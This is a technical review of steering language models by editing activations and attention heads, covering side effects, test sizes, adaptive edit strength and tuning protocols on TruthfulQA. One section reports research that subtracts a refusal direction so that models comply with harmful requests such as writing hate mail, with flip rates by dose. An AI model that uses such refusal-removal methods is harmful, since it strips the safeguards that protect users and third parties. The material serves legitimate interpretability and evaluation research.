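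About 64% of the variation in the changes lay along a single axis, from elaborate to terse answers. Steering towards minimal answers, for instance, lowered the ratings for giving examples by 0.92 and for initiative by 0.90. Differences in answer length explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, so the axis reflects more than word count. Roughly half of the significant side effects changed little when the researchers removed this axis.

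Side effects also weren't symmetrical. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering each one significantly affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

Judge models produced all these ratings. A second judge ranked answers much as the first did, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, their agreement with the judge met the preset standard for only four. The evidence that side effects are common is stronger than the evidence about any single pair.

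### How well a forecast works

Comparing directions is a common but unreliable way to predict side effects. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its measured effect on refusals, so a vector nearly at right angles to that direction may still change them. Across all behaviours, raw cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects. It also can't capture pairs of behaviours whose effects on each other have opposite signs, because the cosine is the same whichever behaviour is steered.

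Their alternative uses only answers from the unedited model. They trained a linear map W that predicts activations a few layers after the edit from those at the edited layer. They also trained a probe rⱼ at the later layer to predict the rating of each behaviour j. If vᵢ is the steering direction for behaviour i, the forecast is:

predicted side effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

The product W vᵢ estimates what the added vector becomes by the later layer, and the probe estimates how that change affects behaviour j.

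For behaviours left out of the fitting, the forecasts had an average rank correlation of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured side effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecasts got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 66% to 75% for raw cosine and 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The difference in direction accuracy between the forecasts and raw cosine wasn't statistically clear in any model.

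The method was worse at finding the largest side effects. The forecast flagged a tenth of all pairs, and these included only about a fifth of the pairs with the largest measured effects. Going by which behaviours usually change under steering worked better, but that requires measurements from many earlier edits. Forecasts can therefore help in choosing which behaviours to test first, but the tests are still needed.

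### From layer edits to head edits

Head edits, like the whole-layer edits in these two evaluations, add vectors to the residual stream, so they probably affect unrelated behaviours too. Direct evidence also shows that head edits can reduce knowledge. Besides the losses in Llama 2-7B-chat, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that MMLU accuracy generally fell as K and α increased.

The sizes of the effects don't carry over to head edits, which use different vectors, often act in several layers at once, and may contain less unrelated material. Izawa and colleagues found that editing three heads gave a better balance of persona and coherence than whole-layer edits in most comparisons. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reached a similar conclusion for edits meant to stop a model abandoning correct answers. Edits to the residual stream or feed-forward layers sometimes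 worked but often degraded the text, and stronger edits didn't change behaviour consistently. Both papers compared how well the edits controlled behaviour and how good the text was, so they don't show that head edits preserve more knowledge for the same effect on the target behaviour.

A researcher could adapt the forecasting formula to head edits by replacing vᵢ with Δ, the total vector that a head edit adds to a layer. For edits in several layers, they could fit a map for each layer and add the predictions, although this would ignore interactions between the edits. Ong and colleagues tested only whole-layer edits, so the formula's accuracy for head edits is unknown.

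### How many questions a test needs

A loss of one or two points is easy to miss on a small benchmark. The most efficient test gives the same questions to the edited and unedited models and compares the answers one by one. Let b be the share of questions that change from right to wrong and c the share that change from wrong to right. The net loss is d = b − c, and the share of answers that change is D = b + c. For n questions:

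standard error of d = √((D − d²) / n)

To have an 80% chance of detecting a loss of d at the usual 5% significance level, the test needs about:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 the chance of detection.

| Answers that change between right and wrong | Questions to detect a 2-point loss | Questions to detect a 1-point loss |
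|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 3,900 |
| 10% | 2,000 | 7,800 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 15,700 |

Comparing two models on separate sets of questions requires far more questions than testing both on the same set. At an accuracy of about 40%, detecting a loss of one percentage point would take about 37,500 questions for each model.

A pilot with a few hundred questions gives a rough estimate of D, which is likely to rise with α. The full MMLU test can detect a one-point loss if no more than about 18% of answers change. If 10% of answers change, the smallest loss that can be detected is about 3 points with the 817 questions of TruthfulQA and about 9 points with a set of 100 safety prompts.

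A test can miss a real loss, so a confidence interval is more informative than a non-significant result. Suppose that out of 5,000 questions, 6% change from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 1.9. This interval rules out a loss of 2 points but not one of 1.5.

Even when the edit has done no harm, ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Dividing the significance level by ten fixes this but requires about 70% more questions for each test. Naming two or three main tests in advance and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer extra questions.

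### A minimum set of checks

The sizes below assume that 10% of answers change and make no correction for multiple tests.

| Check | Prompts | Loss it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, full test | 14,000 | Under 1 point |
| Maths problems with written-out solutions | 2,000 | 2 points |
| Factual questions answered in free text, scored as right, wrong or declined | 2,000 | 2 points |
| Harmless requests, scored for refusal | 2,000 | 2 points |
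| Harmful requests, scored for unsafe answers | 2,000 | 2 points |
| Ratings of unrelated behaviours | 320 | About 2% of the scale |

MMLU isn't enough on its own, because a model's score can stay the same while the text it generates gets much worse. The maths problems test whether the model can still reason over many steps, and the factual questions distinguish a model that has lost knowledge from one that is avoiding the answer. GSM8K, a common set of maths word problems, has 1,319 test questions, enough to detect a loss of about 2.4 points.

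The last row is extrapolated from the results of Ong and colleagues, who could detect changes of 0.10 to 0.12 on their four-point scale using 96 prompts with 20 answers each. Detecting a change of 0.06 with the same procedure would take more than three times as many prompts. The ratings should at least cover level of detail, initiative and stated uncertainty, since the strongest pattern in their data ran from elaborate to terse answers.

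The test must apply the edit at the same token positions as in normal use, because the choice of positions can greatly affect the results. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) steers with sparse-autoencoder features instead of heads. On MMLU, its method and the baseline performed comparably when they steered only the last token of the prompt. When they steered every token, the baseline's output at its best settings degenerated into fragments of web addresses.

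Accuracy tests should also use the model's most likely token at each step. With random sampling, even an unedited model changes some of its answers between runs, which raises D and the number of questions needed. If normal use requires sampling, the researcher can draw several answers per question and average their scores, but should still count each question once in n.

Three controls help explain any loss: the unedited model prompted to show the target behaviour, an edit of the same size to random heads, and the original edit with the sign of α reversed.

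## Varying the strength by prompt and by token

An edit with a fixed α changes every answer with the same strength, whether or not the answer needs it. Unedited Llama 2-7B-chat already answers about two thirds of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully. An α large enough to correct the other third also disturbs the answers that were right, while a smaller α leaves more false answers uncorrected. Theory predicts the same problem, because the best α in each context depends on how likely the target words were before the edit. Adaptive methods measure, as the model runs, how strong an edit each answer or token needs.

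Varying the strength can't fix every failure of a fixed edit. Braun (2025) notes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that whole-layer vectors that work on average can have almost no effect on some prompts and the opposite of the intended effect on others. When the effect is reversed, a larger α makes it worse.

### How much the right dose varies between prompts

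Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, tried many doses on each prompt, so their results show how much choosing the best dose for each could gain. They edited the residual stream, rather than heads, at layer 16 of two 8-billion-parameter chat models. They subtracted a refusal vector to make the model comply with harmful requests, or added it to make the model refuse harmless ones. They counted a prompt as "flipped" if at least one dose produced the target behaviour without the text degenerating into repetition.

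The next table shows results for Tülu-3-8B at fixed doses, with a vector computed from the safety dataset WildGuardMix. Each benchmark contributed 100 prompts, and all figures are percentages. An answer can count as both compliant and degenerate.

| Dose | Harmful requests: complied | Degenerate | Ordinary requests: refused | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 39 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
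| 6 | 80 | 1 | 99 | 39 |
| 8 | 88 | 18 | 99 | 99 |
| 10 | 77 | 78 | – | – |

(Doses are on a nominal scale. In this model, the added vector is 1.36 times as long as the dose.)

Among the fixed doses in the table that make at most a tenth of the answers degenerate, the best flips 80% of the harmful requests and 56% of the ordinary ones. With a separate dose for each prompt, Bodin and colleagues could flip 99% of the prompts in their two harmful benchmarks and 97% of the ordinary requests. An odd-numbered fixed dose might narrow the gap somewhat.

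The median lowest dose that worked was 4 for ordinary requests but only 1 for one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The gap between a dose that works and one that ruins the text also varies. A request for hate mail first flipped at 7.5, and the answer was already degenerate at 8. A question about using libel to harm someone's career flipped at 3.5, and the degenerate example came from a dose of 9. The first range is so narrow that no fixed dose leaves a comfortable margin for both prompts.

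These figures are upper limits on what an adaptive method could achieve, because the researchers picked each dose after a judge model had seen the answers, while a working system has to predict it. Trying many doses also gives each prompt several chances to flip by luck, and a random direction flipped 12% of the harmful requests. The results depend on the quality of the direction too. With a vector from another dataset, Do-Not-Answer, only 46% of the harmful requests flipped at any dose, so even a perfect choice of strength would have failed on more than half.

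### Steering with backtracking, step by step

Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking, which Cheng and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, uses the attention heads it edits to predict how strongly to edit them. It selects K heads with truth probes, as Inference-Time Intervention does. It also takes the offsets from the probes' weights and uses the probes' predictions to monitor the answer as the model generates it.

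The model starts writing without any edit. From the tenth token on, the program averages the probes' estimates that the answer is going wrong:

p = (1/K) Σₕ (1 − pₕ)

Here pₕ is the probability of truth according to the probe on head h. If p stays at or below a threshold β, the model carries on unedited. If p exceeds β, the program deletes the last ten tokens and sets the strength:

r = α p

The model then rewrites the deleted tokens and finishes the answer with the edit zₕ′ = zₕ + r θₕ applied to each chosen head, where θₕ is the probe's weight vector.

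Suppose K is 3, α is 60 and β is 0.4. After token 14, the three probes give truth probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. The average deviation is (0.45 + 0.60 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.60, which is above the threshold, so the program keeps the first 4 tokens and rewrites the rest with r = 36. An average deviation of 0.45 would have given r = 27, and one of 0.39 would not have triggered an edit.

In the published algorithm, the program stops checking once it triggers, and r stays the same until the answer ends. The strength therefore varies between answers but changes at most once within an answer. It also can't vary much, since with these settings every edited answer gets a strength between 24 and 60.

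The program sets the strength after part of the answer has been generated because the question alone gives little indication of whether the answer will be true. When Cheng and colleagues applied a classifier to TruthfulQA's questions without answers, most of the truth probabilities fell between 0.3 and 0.5. Setting the strength from the question alone lowered True\*Info from 80.6% to 72.6%. Conditional activation steering, a whole-layer method that also relies on the prompt, scored 58.3%, below the unedited model. That method was designed for safety, where the request itself often shows whether the model should refuse.

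### Results on TruthfulQA

The next table gives the scores for Llama 2-7B-chat. The last row shows a variant that replaces the trained probes with a comparison to the average true and average false activation, and uses the raw difference of means as its offset.

| Edit | True | Info | True\*Info | Minimum both | MC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8 | 99.5 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 33.4 |
| Inference-Time Intervention | 94.5 | 80.6 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 38.3 |
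| Backtracking, probes | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 48.7 |
| Backtracking, class averages | 88.4 | 95.0 | 83.9 | 83.4 | 46.1 |

The probe version kept almost the same truthfulness as the fixed edit and recovered about 5 points of informativeness. The simpler variant had the best balance, scoring 5.5 points lower on True than the probe version but 9 points higher on Info.

Adapting the strength doesn't remove the need to choose α, because Info still fell as K or α grew. A longer sweep of α shows a more complicated pattern at low strengths.

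| α | True | Info | True\*Info | MC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67.2 | 84.4 | 56.7 | 53.0 |
| 15 | 73.7 | 88.9 | 65.5 | 60.1 |
| 35 | 82.0 | 93.9 | 77.0 | 62.7 |
| 50 | 87.2 | 91.8 | 80.1 | 64.5 |
| 60 | 93.9 | 85.8 | 80.6 | 66.6 |
| 65 | 95.1 | 77.2 | 73.5 | 68.6 |
| 100 | 97.8 | 18.5 | 18.1 | 74.4 |
| 500 | 90.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 75.5 |

The α with the best True\*Info is close to a steep drop in Info, which falls by almost 9 points between α = 60 and α = 65. An α of 50 gives nearly the same True\*Info and is further from the drop. MC2 was highest at α = 500, where only 6% of the written answers were informative.

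In the first row of the sweep, Info was 15 points lower than in the unedited model, even though an α of 2 is a tiny edit. At β = 0.9, where the program should hardly ever intervene, Info was also 84.4% and True\*Info was 54.9%. An edit that rarely happens can't make 15% of the answers uninformative, so the unedited scores probably come from different conditions, such as another prompt or length limit. If 54.9% is the true starting point, the method gained about 26 points instead of 14, and at α = 60 it did not reduce informativeness overall. The comparison with Inference-Time Intervention is also uncertain, because its answers may have come from either set-up.

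### Does the method spare answers that were already right?

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains partly to leaving correct answers alone. Their own counts of when the program intervened make this doubtful.

| β | Answers edited | Triggered by token 10 | Triggered after token 20 | True\*Info |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 407 | 304 | 9 | 80.6 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 166 | 75 | 78.4 |
| 0.6 | 352 | 21 | 222 | 63.3 |

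The evaluation used cross-validation over two runs, which would put about 408 of the 817 questions in each test half. If the counts cover one half, the program edited nearly every answer at β = 0.4, the setting used for the main result. About two thirds of those answers would have been true without any edit. The True and Info scores also suggest that the program edited nearly everything at β = 0.4, because they were exactly the same at β = 0.3 as at β = 0, where it has to edit every answer.

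The threshold seems to matter mostly because it sets how early the edit starts. At β = 0.6, True\*Info fell by 17 points, even though the program still edited about 86% of the answers. Most of the triggers came after token 20, so deleting ten tokens no longer reached the start of the answer.

Other methods can also fail to be selective. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) examined an adapter that changes the model's logits and has a learned gate meant to act on risky tokens. The gate's average value was 0.997, so it was almost always fully open, and the tokens it changed were spread evenly over the answers. Tests of adaptive edits should therefore report how often the edit acts.

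### What each part contributes

Together, the ablations and the threshold sweep separate the effect of the threshold from that of scaling the strength. Each cell gives True\*Info first and MC1 second.

| | Same strength for all edited answers | Strength scaled by p |
|---|---|---|
| Edit every answer | 76.1 / 38.3 | 78.2 / 46.6 |
| Edit only above the threshold | 82.1 / 43.0 | 80.6 / 48.7 |

Scaling the strength adapts the size of the edit, but it didn't improve the written answers once the threshold was in place. True\*Info was 1.5 points higher without scaling, a difference small enough to be chance. Scaling did raise MC1 by 5.7 points, which is less likely to be chance. With 817 questions, the standard error of that difference would be only about 1.6 points even if a fifth of the results had changed.

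The way the two scores work may explain the split. In a multiple-choice test, the program presumably processes each reference answer as though the model had written it and sets a strength for that answer. False answers would then tend to get a stronger edit than true ones. A strong edit makes almost any fixed text less probable, so the false answers would lose probability even if the direction had nothing to do with truth. MC1 would then partly measure how well the probes classify the reference answers. Ranking the answers by the probes alone and using random directions with the same strengths would help test this explanation.

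Results on other multiple-choice tasks fit this explanation. Accuracy rose from 60.2% to 93.5% on StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, but only from 60.2% to 62.4% on MMLU. A probe trained on labelled examples can probably learn to recognise a sensible ending much more easily than it can learn the answers to exam questions.

Removing backtracking lowered scores far more than removing the scaling did. When the edit affected only the tokens after the trigger, True\*Info fell to 62.1% and MC1 to 35.0%. By then, the model has often stated the falsehood, and later words tend to stay consistent with it. Deleting everything and starting again did slightly better than deleting ten tokens (81.6% on True\*Info). Waiting for the complete answer before deciding gave 82.0% on True\*Info and the highest MC1, 50.7%.

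All these comparisons contain unexplained variation. True was 80.7% at β = 0.2 but 90.5% at both 0 and 0.3. Any answer that triggers at a threshold of 0.3 also triggers at 0.2, so the three runs should have matched if other settings were the same. Differences of a few points between versions are therefore weak evidence.

The multiple-choice gains did extend to other models. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, MC1 on TruthfulQA rose from 50.0% to 69.0%. Probes and offsets from TruthfulQA also raised Llama 2-7B-chat's MC2 on Natural Questions from 49.5% to 59.3%, and on TriviaQA from 61.2% to 67.6%. The fixed edit also raised both scores, but Yin and colleagues, using a different metric, found that it lowered the same model's performance on these benchmarks.

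### Other adaptive edits to heads

SADI picks positions where contrasting examples produce different activations, then rescales those activations element by element. The size of the change therefore depends on the current input, without a threshold or backtracking. On the six multiple-choice tasks that Cheng and colleagues used besides TruthfulQA, SADI averaged 66.1%, compared with 65.1% for the unedited model. Its TruthfulQA answers were less evasive than the fixed edit's but more often false, so it is a reasonable choice if evasive answers are the main concern, though this evidence comes from a single model.

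ACT is closer to the backtracking method. *PIXEL* (2025) describes it as scaling the strength by probe outputs. Cheng and colleagues list only multiple-choice scores for ACT, so its effect on evasiveness is unknown.

### Choosing which tokens to steer

The program can also keep the strength fixed and choose which tokens to edit. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) tested this with whole-layer edits to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that reduced toxicity or induced fear or sadness. Every method used the same direction, α and budget (the share of tokens it could edit).

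Their simpler rule projects each token's activation onto the steering direction and edits the tokens that are least aligned with the target behaviour. The second rule adds a memory. If e is the current token's shortfall from a target alignment and ē is a running average of recent shortfalls, then:

chance of editing the token = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

The program limits the result to between 0 and 1. The constant p₀ keeps the rule within its budget, and κ₁ and κ₂ set how strongly the rule reacts to the current token and to recent ones. A single badly aligned word has little effect on ē, but a passage that drifts from the target raises ē and leads to more edits.

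The next table shows the quality of Gemma's answers to ordinary instructions under the toxicity edit.

| Tokens edited | Perplexity | Repetition | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.0 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| All | 41.2 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| Half, at random | 30.2 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| Half, least aligned | 24.5 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Half, with memory | 23.9 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

On the emotion targets, the rule with memory achieved about 90% of the full edit's effect while editing roughly half the tokens. At the smallest budgets, both rules had two to three times the effect of random selection. Computing the alignment takes one dot product per token, so the extra computation is negligible.

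The experiment does not compare selective editing with the obvious alternative, a weaker edit to every token. The disturbance from a small edit grows with α², so editing a share p of the tokens at strength α causes about the same total disturbance as editing all of them at α√p. The selective edit gains more only if pushing the chosen tokens is more than 1/√p times as effective as pushing an average token. That factor is 1.4 when the program edits half the tokens and 2.2 when it edits a fifth. The advantage over random selection at small budgets is about this size, so selection may be no better than lowering α.

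### Is the extra machinery worth it?

The extra computation is the smallest drawback. The backtracking method evaluates a few dozen short dot products per token and rewrites at most ten tokens per answer, which adds about 20% to the computation for a 50-token answer and 3% for a 300-token one. Waiting for the full answer roughly doubles the computation for every answer the program edits. A chat program that shows text as it is generated would also have to hold back the latest ten tokens, since it might replace them. Because the strength varies, the edit no longer fits in a constant bias, but the program can store each layer's total edit at a strength of 1 and multiply it by r.

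Tuning is a larger drawback. The method requires choosing β and the number of deleted tokens in addition to K and α. For the six multiple-choice tasks, the search covered 4 thresholds and 26 strengths, or 104 combinations, and each added setting increases the risk of fitting noise. The settings also interact, because raising β makes the edit both rarer and later. Even K is uncertain in the published results, since the list of settings gives 24 heads but the sweep found the best True\*Info at 18.

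The right baseline is a fixed edit to the same heads, with its own search over α. It should include a run whose strength equals the average r of the adaptive edit, because otherwise the adaptive edit may do better only because it is typically weaker. If the fixed edit damages many good answers, the next step is to use a threshold to decide which answers to edit and apply the same strength to all of them. This did at least as well on written answers as scaling the strength. Scaling is worth adding only if it improves generated text on validation data.

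The researcher should also count how many answers changed from right to wrong, since True\*Info can rise even if the method makes some right answers wrong. Running the fixed edit at five or six strengths on a random sample of prompts shows how much the best strength varies between prompts. If one α works for nearly all of them, an adaptive method can improve little on the fixed edit.

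## Tuning both settings without overfitting the test set

If a researcher tries 25 combinations of K and α and reports the best score, that score is partly due to luck. The winning combination probably suited those particular questions and will usually score lower on new ones. The standard protection is to choose every setting on validation data, then score the finished edit once on a separate test set. This is difficult with TruthfulQA because it is small and its questions can influence an edit in many ways.

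### How test questions leak into an edit

| Choice | How test questions can affect it |
|---|---|
| Ranking of heads | The probes train or validate on answers to test questions |
| Directions and standard deviations | The averages include activations from test answers |
| K and α | The researcher picks the pair with the best test score |
| Thresholds and token positions | The researcher adjusts them after seeing test results |
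| Prompt | Its wording or examples come from trials on test questions |
| Judge | The researcher picks the judge, or the judge's instructions, that favours the edit |
| Main score | The researcher picks True, MC1 or True\*Info after seeing all three |

Splitting question-answer pairs at random can also leak information between the training and validation sets. TruthfulQA has several reference answers per question, about seven on average in IBM's version, so if four fifths of the pairs go into the training set, almost every validation pair shares its question with a training pair. Reference answers to the same question often paraphrase each other, so a probe can look accurate just by matching paraphrases. Each question and all its answers should stay on the same side of the split.

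*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* follows this rule, though it trains a probe on whole-layer activations instead of editing heads. It uses the probe to correct the probabilities of multiple-choice answers. The researchers also avoided a leak between benchmarks by dividing MMLU's 14,000 test questions into training, validation and evaluation sets. They didn't use the roughly 90,000 extra training questions that come with MMLU because many also appear in other benchmarks, including some the researchers wanted to use as tests.

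Ranking heads is also a search, with 1,024 candidates in LLaMA-7B. On a validation set of 41 questions with seven answers each, a probe on a head that carried no information about truth would score around 50%, with a standard error of about 3 points. If all 1,024 heads were like this, the best probe could still reach about 59% by chance. The top heads in IBM's run scored nearly 80%, far above that level. A large K also includes lower-ranked heads, which may not be far above it.

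An edit can change which questions are scored. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows a document in its prompt when the document contradicts what the model remembers. They first had to find facts the model knew without a document. If the edit is active during this step, each edit strength produces its own list of known facts. Their usual score also left out answers that did not clearly match either the document or memory, and the edit made such answers more common. Counting them changed the estimated effect of one whole-layer edit from −4 points to −16 and removed a false bump from a dose-response curve. Gupta and Gupta recommend using the unedited model to choose one fixed list of questions, keeping every question in the denominator, and reporting the share of unclear answers separately.

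### How a search inflates its best score

Suppose 25 settings are equally good, and with each of them the model gives a true and informative answer 45% of the time. On 41 questions, a twentieth of TruthfulQA, the standard error of one setting's score is:

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 41) = 0.078, or 7.8 points

If the 25 scores varied independently, the highest would on average be 1.97 standard errors above the true value. The winner would score about 60%, even though it was no better than the others.

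In practice, all the settings face the same questions. An easy sample raises every score together, so it doesn't favour any setting. Only the questions on which the settings get different results can decide the winner. If two settings typically differ on a share D of n questions, the expected inflation is about:

inflation ≈ 1.97 × √(D / 2n)

| Questions on which two settings differ | 41 questions | 82 questions | 400 questions |
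|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9 points | 3.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 6.9 points | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| 20% | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Independent scores | 15.3 points | 10.8 points | 4.9 points |

Going from 41 to 400 questions cuts the inflation by about two thirds. The number of settings matters less. The factor is 1.97 for 25 settings and only about 2.5 for 104, the number of combinations Cheng and colleagues searched for each of their multiple-choice tasks. If one setting is much better than the rest, the inflation is smaller because that setting scores highest mostly due to its real advantage, not chance.

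A small validation set also makes it hard to find the best setting. If two settings differ on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gap between their scores is 4.9 points with 41 questions and 1.6 points with 400. A real advantage of 3 points would often go unnoticed in the smaller set.

Searching for the best setting also favours noisy methods, even when every method gets the same number of tries. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, True\*Info varied between runs by about 5 points for the difference of means but only about 1 point for the probe weights. Choosing the best of five equally good strengths, each run once, would inflate the difference-of-means score by up to 6 points and the probe-weight score by about 1.

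### Two protocols on TruthfulQA

Li and colleagues set K and α using 81 questions, about a tenth of TruthfulQA. They then used two-fold cross-validation. They found the heads and directions on one half of the benchmark and tested the edit on the other, then swapped the halves and repeated the process so that each question in them was used for testing once.

They don't mention removing the 81 questions from the test halves, and a later experiment suggests that the questions stayed in. Yin and colleagues say they followed the same set-up, with 326 questions for training, 82 for validation and 407 for testing. That accounts for 815 of the 817 questions, leaving too few for a separate set of 81.

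The leak probably had little effect on the results. Suppose all 81 questions were used to choose among 25 settings, and the settings differed on 10% of them. The chosen setting's score on the 81 questions would be about 5 points too high. Because these questions make up a tenth of the benchmark, the overall score would be about half a point too high, or about one point if the settings' scores were independent. The reported gains in True\*Info are much larger, between 13 and 33 points. K and α for Alpaca and Vicuna appear to have come from the LLaMA-7B sweep, in which case the effect on their results should be even smaller.

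The more serious weakness is that 81 questions are too few to locate the best setting precisely. If two settings give different results on 10% of the questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the sweep gives little reason to prefer 48 heads to 32 or 64. The defaults of 48 heads and a strength of 15 are therefore rough estimates for one model.

Yin and colleagues handled α more carefully, tuning it for their Inference-Time Intervention baseline on separate validation data. They based their advice about K for their own method, LoFiT, partly on test accuracy curves for CLUTRR and MQuAKE. CLUTRR has 450 test questions. Picking the highest-scoring of five equally good values of K on those questions would raise the measured accuracy by about 1.2 points if the values differed on 10% of the questions.

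An error of that size is tiny compared with LoFiT's lead over Inference-Time Intervention, which averaged more than 20 points. But it is as large as most of the differences between LoFiT and the other trained methods, RED and LoRA, whose averages were within about 1.5 points of LoFiT's. Yin and colleagues published results for both 3% and 10% of the heads, so readers can see how much the results depend on that choice.

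### A side-effect limit that overruled the best score

Gupta and Gupta show how to choose the strength by limiting side effects. They edited the residual stream of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct at layer 21, using a difference-of-means direction that made the model more likely to follow the document. They tested each strength on the same 137 questions and measured KL divergence at the edited position.

| α | Answers that followed the document | KL divergence |
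|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 0 |
| 20 | 56.9% | 0.076 |
| 25 | 56.9% | 0.117 |
| 30 | 58.4% | 0.170 |
| 40 | 56.2% | 0.303 |

The effect was largest at α = 30, but the KL divergence there exceeded 0.1, a limit Gupta and Gupta took from earlier research on refusal. The largest tested value within the limit was α = 20. A model they fine-tuned for the task followed the document 75.9% of the time, so at α = 20 the edit achieved 35% of the gain from fine-tuning, and at α = 30 it achieved 40%.

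The limit lowered the score by only two answers out of 137, from 58.4% to 56.9%. Without it, the KL divergence more than doubled. At α = 20, every answer that had followed the document before the edit still did. At α = 25, the edit improved 16 answers and worsened 2, for the same net gain as at α = 20.

Choosing the strength by a KL limit also reduces selection noise. Gupta and Gupta used the same 137 questions to draw the curve and to report the effect, which would normally inflate the result. But they chose α = 20 because it was the largest strength below the limit, so a lucky score at that strength couldn't have affected the choice.

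There is no special reason to use 0.1 as the KL divergence limit for head edits. The limit applied here to one token position, whereas the KL divergence of 0.40 for Inference-Time Intervention on LLaMA-7B was measured on ordinary web text. A researcher who reuses a limit also has to measure KL divergence the same way. Researchers also need checks other than KL divergence. At α = 20, MMLU accuracy fell from 42.3% to 40.0% on 1,000 questions, which is too few to tell whether the loss was real.

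### A procedure for choosing K and α

The procedure below uses nested splits, meaning the researcher chooses the settings within one part of the data and tests them on another. The numbers are for TruthfulQA.

1. Before any tuning, write down the main score, the judge and its instructions, the prompt, the settings to try, and the largest acceptable side effects.
2. Put 408 questions aside as the test set. Divide the other 409 into five groups, keeping all the answers to a question together.
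3. Rank the heads and compute the directions on four groups, then generate answers to the questions in the fifth. Repeat until each group has served as the validation group once.
4. Start with a coarse grid, such as five values of K and five strengths for each. Discard the settings that exceed a side-effect limit, then try a few more values around the best of the rest.
5. Among the settings that remain, choose the smallest dose whose score is within one standard error of the best.
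6. Recompute the heads and directions on all 409 questions with the chosen K and α. Run the test once, together with the unedited model, a prompting baseline and an edit to random heads.
7. Swap the two halves and repeat the whole process, without using the first test result to change the plan.

The rotation in step 3 gives 409 validation questions, compared with 82 for the split that Yin and colleagues used. With 25 settings, the model must therefore generate 10,225 answers instead of 2,050. Ranking the heads five times adds little computation, because every fit can reuse the recorded activations.

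A finer grid has limited value. With 409 questions, if two settings disagree on 10% of them, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.6 points. If raising α from 14 to 15 changes the true score by half a point, the validation data can't show which is better, and trying both only adds another chance to fit noise. The extra settings in step 4 are mainly useful where the score or a side effect changes quickly.

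The rule in step 5 needs a common scale for dose, because one setting can have a higher K but a lower α than another. KL divergence on ordinary text can serve as that scale. In the invented example below, the researcher has decided to accept a drop in coherence of at most 5 points.

| K | α | True and informative | KL divergence | Drop in coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 15 | 41.0% | 0.12 | 1 |
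| 48 | 10 | 42.5% | 0.14 | 1 |
| 48 | 15 | 44.5% | 0.28 | 3 |
| 96 | 10 | 45.0% | 0.33 | 4 |
| 48 | 20 | 45.5% | 0.50 | 7 |

The last setting has the best score but fails the coherence limit. The best remaining score is 45.0%, with a standard error of 1.6 points, so any setting at 43.4% or above is close enough. Two settings qualify, and the researcher picks 48 heads at α = 15 because it has the lower KL divergence. This gives up half a point, which may be noise, for a weaker edit. If the unedited model were also within one standard error of the best, the sweep would provide no good reason to edit.

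Side-effect measurements are also noisy, so a setting can stay within a limit by luck, especially if many settings are close to that limit. The researcher should therefore measure side effects again in the final test, on new prompts, and report any limit the edit exceeds.

Once a researcher makes changes based on test results, the test questions become validation data. For example, a researcher who tries a different K after a disappointing score needs new questions to test it. If none are available, the honest alternative is to report the first result along with the later ones.

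Very small tuning sets can also work when results are averaged over many concepts. In *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark made up largely of whole-layer edits, Wu, Arora and colleagues generated answers to ten instructions for each concept at a range of strengths. They chose the best strength on five instructions and scored it on the other five. Five instructions are too few to find the right strength for any one concept, but the errors largely average out over hundreds of concepts, and scoring on separate instructions keeps selection noise from inflating the average.

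### Testing on a second dataset

A held-out half of TruthfulQA shows only whether an edit works on new questions of the same kind. To test whether it works on other tasks, the researcher should also apply the finished edit, without retuning it, to a second dataset.

*CORAL* is a good example to follow for this step. The researchers chose the layer and strength using only validation data, then applied the probe unchanged to the full test sets of four other benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 16 points in all twelve combinations of model and benchmark. The gains depended on the task, and the researchers expect smaller gains on tasks whose reasoning differs more from that in the training questions.

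They ran a version of Inference-Time Intervention on the same benchmarks, and this head edit didn't improve accuracy in any of the twelve cases. It changed accuracy by less than 2 points on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA, two sets of science questions. The reported losses were much larger on HellaSwag, which asks for the best continuation of a passage, and Math-MC, a set of multiple-choice maths problems.

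| Model | HellaSwag: unedited → edited | Ratio | Math-MC: unedited → edited | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81.23 → 74.43 | 0.916 | 44.89 → 27.55 | 0.614 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.56 → 71.07 | 0.916 | 56.78 → 34.85 | 0.614 |
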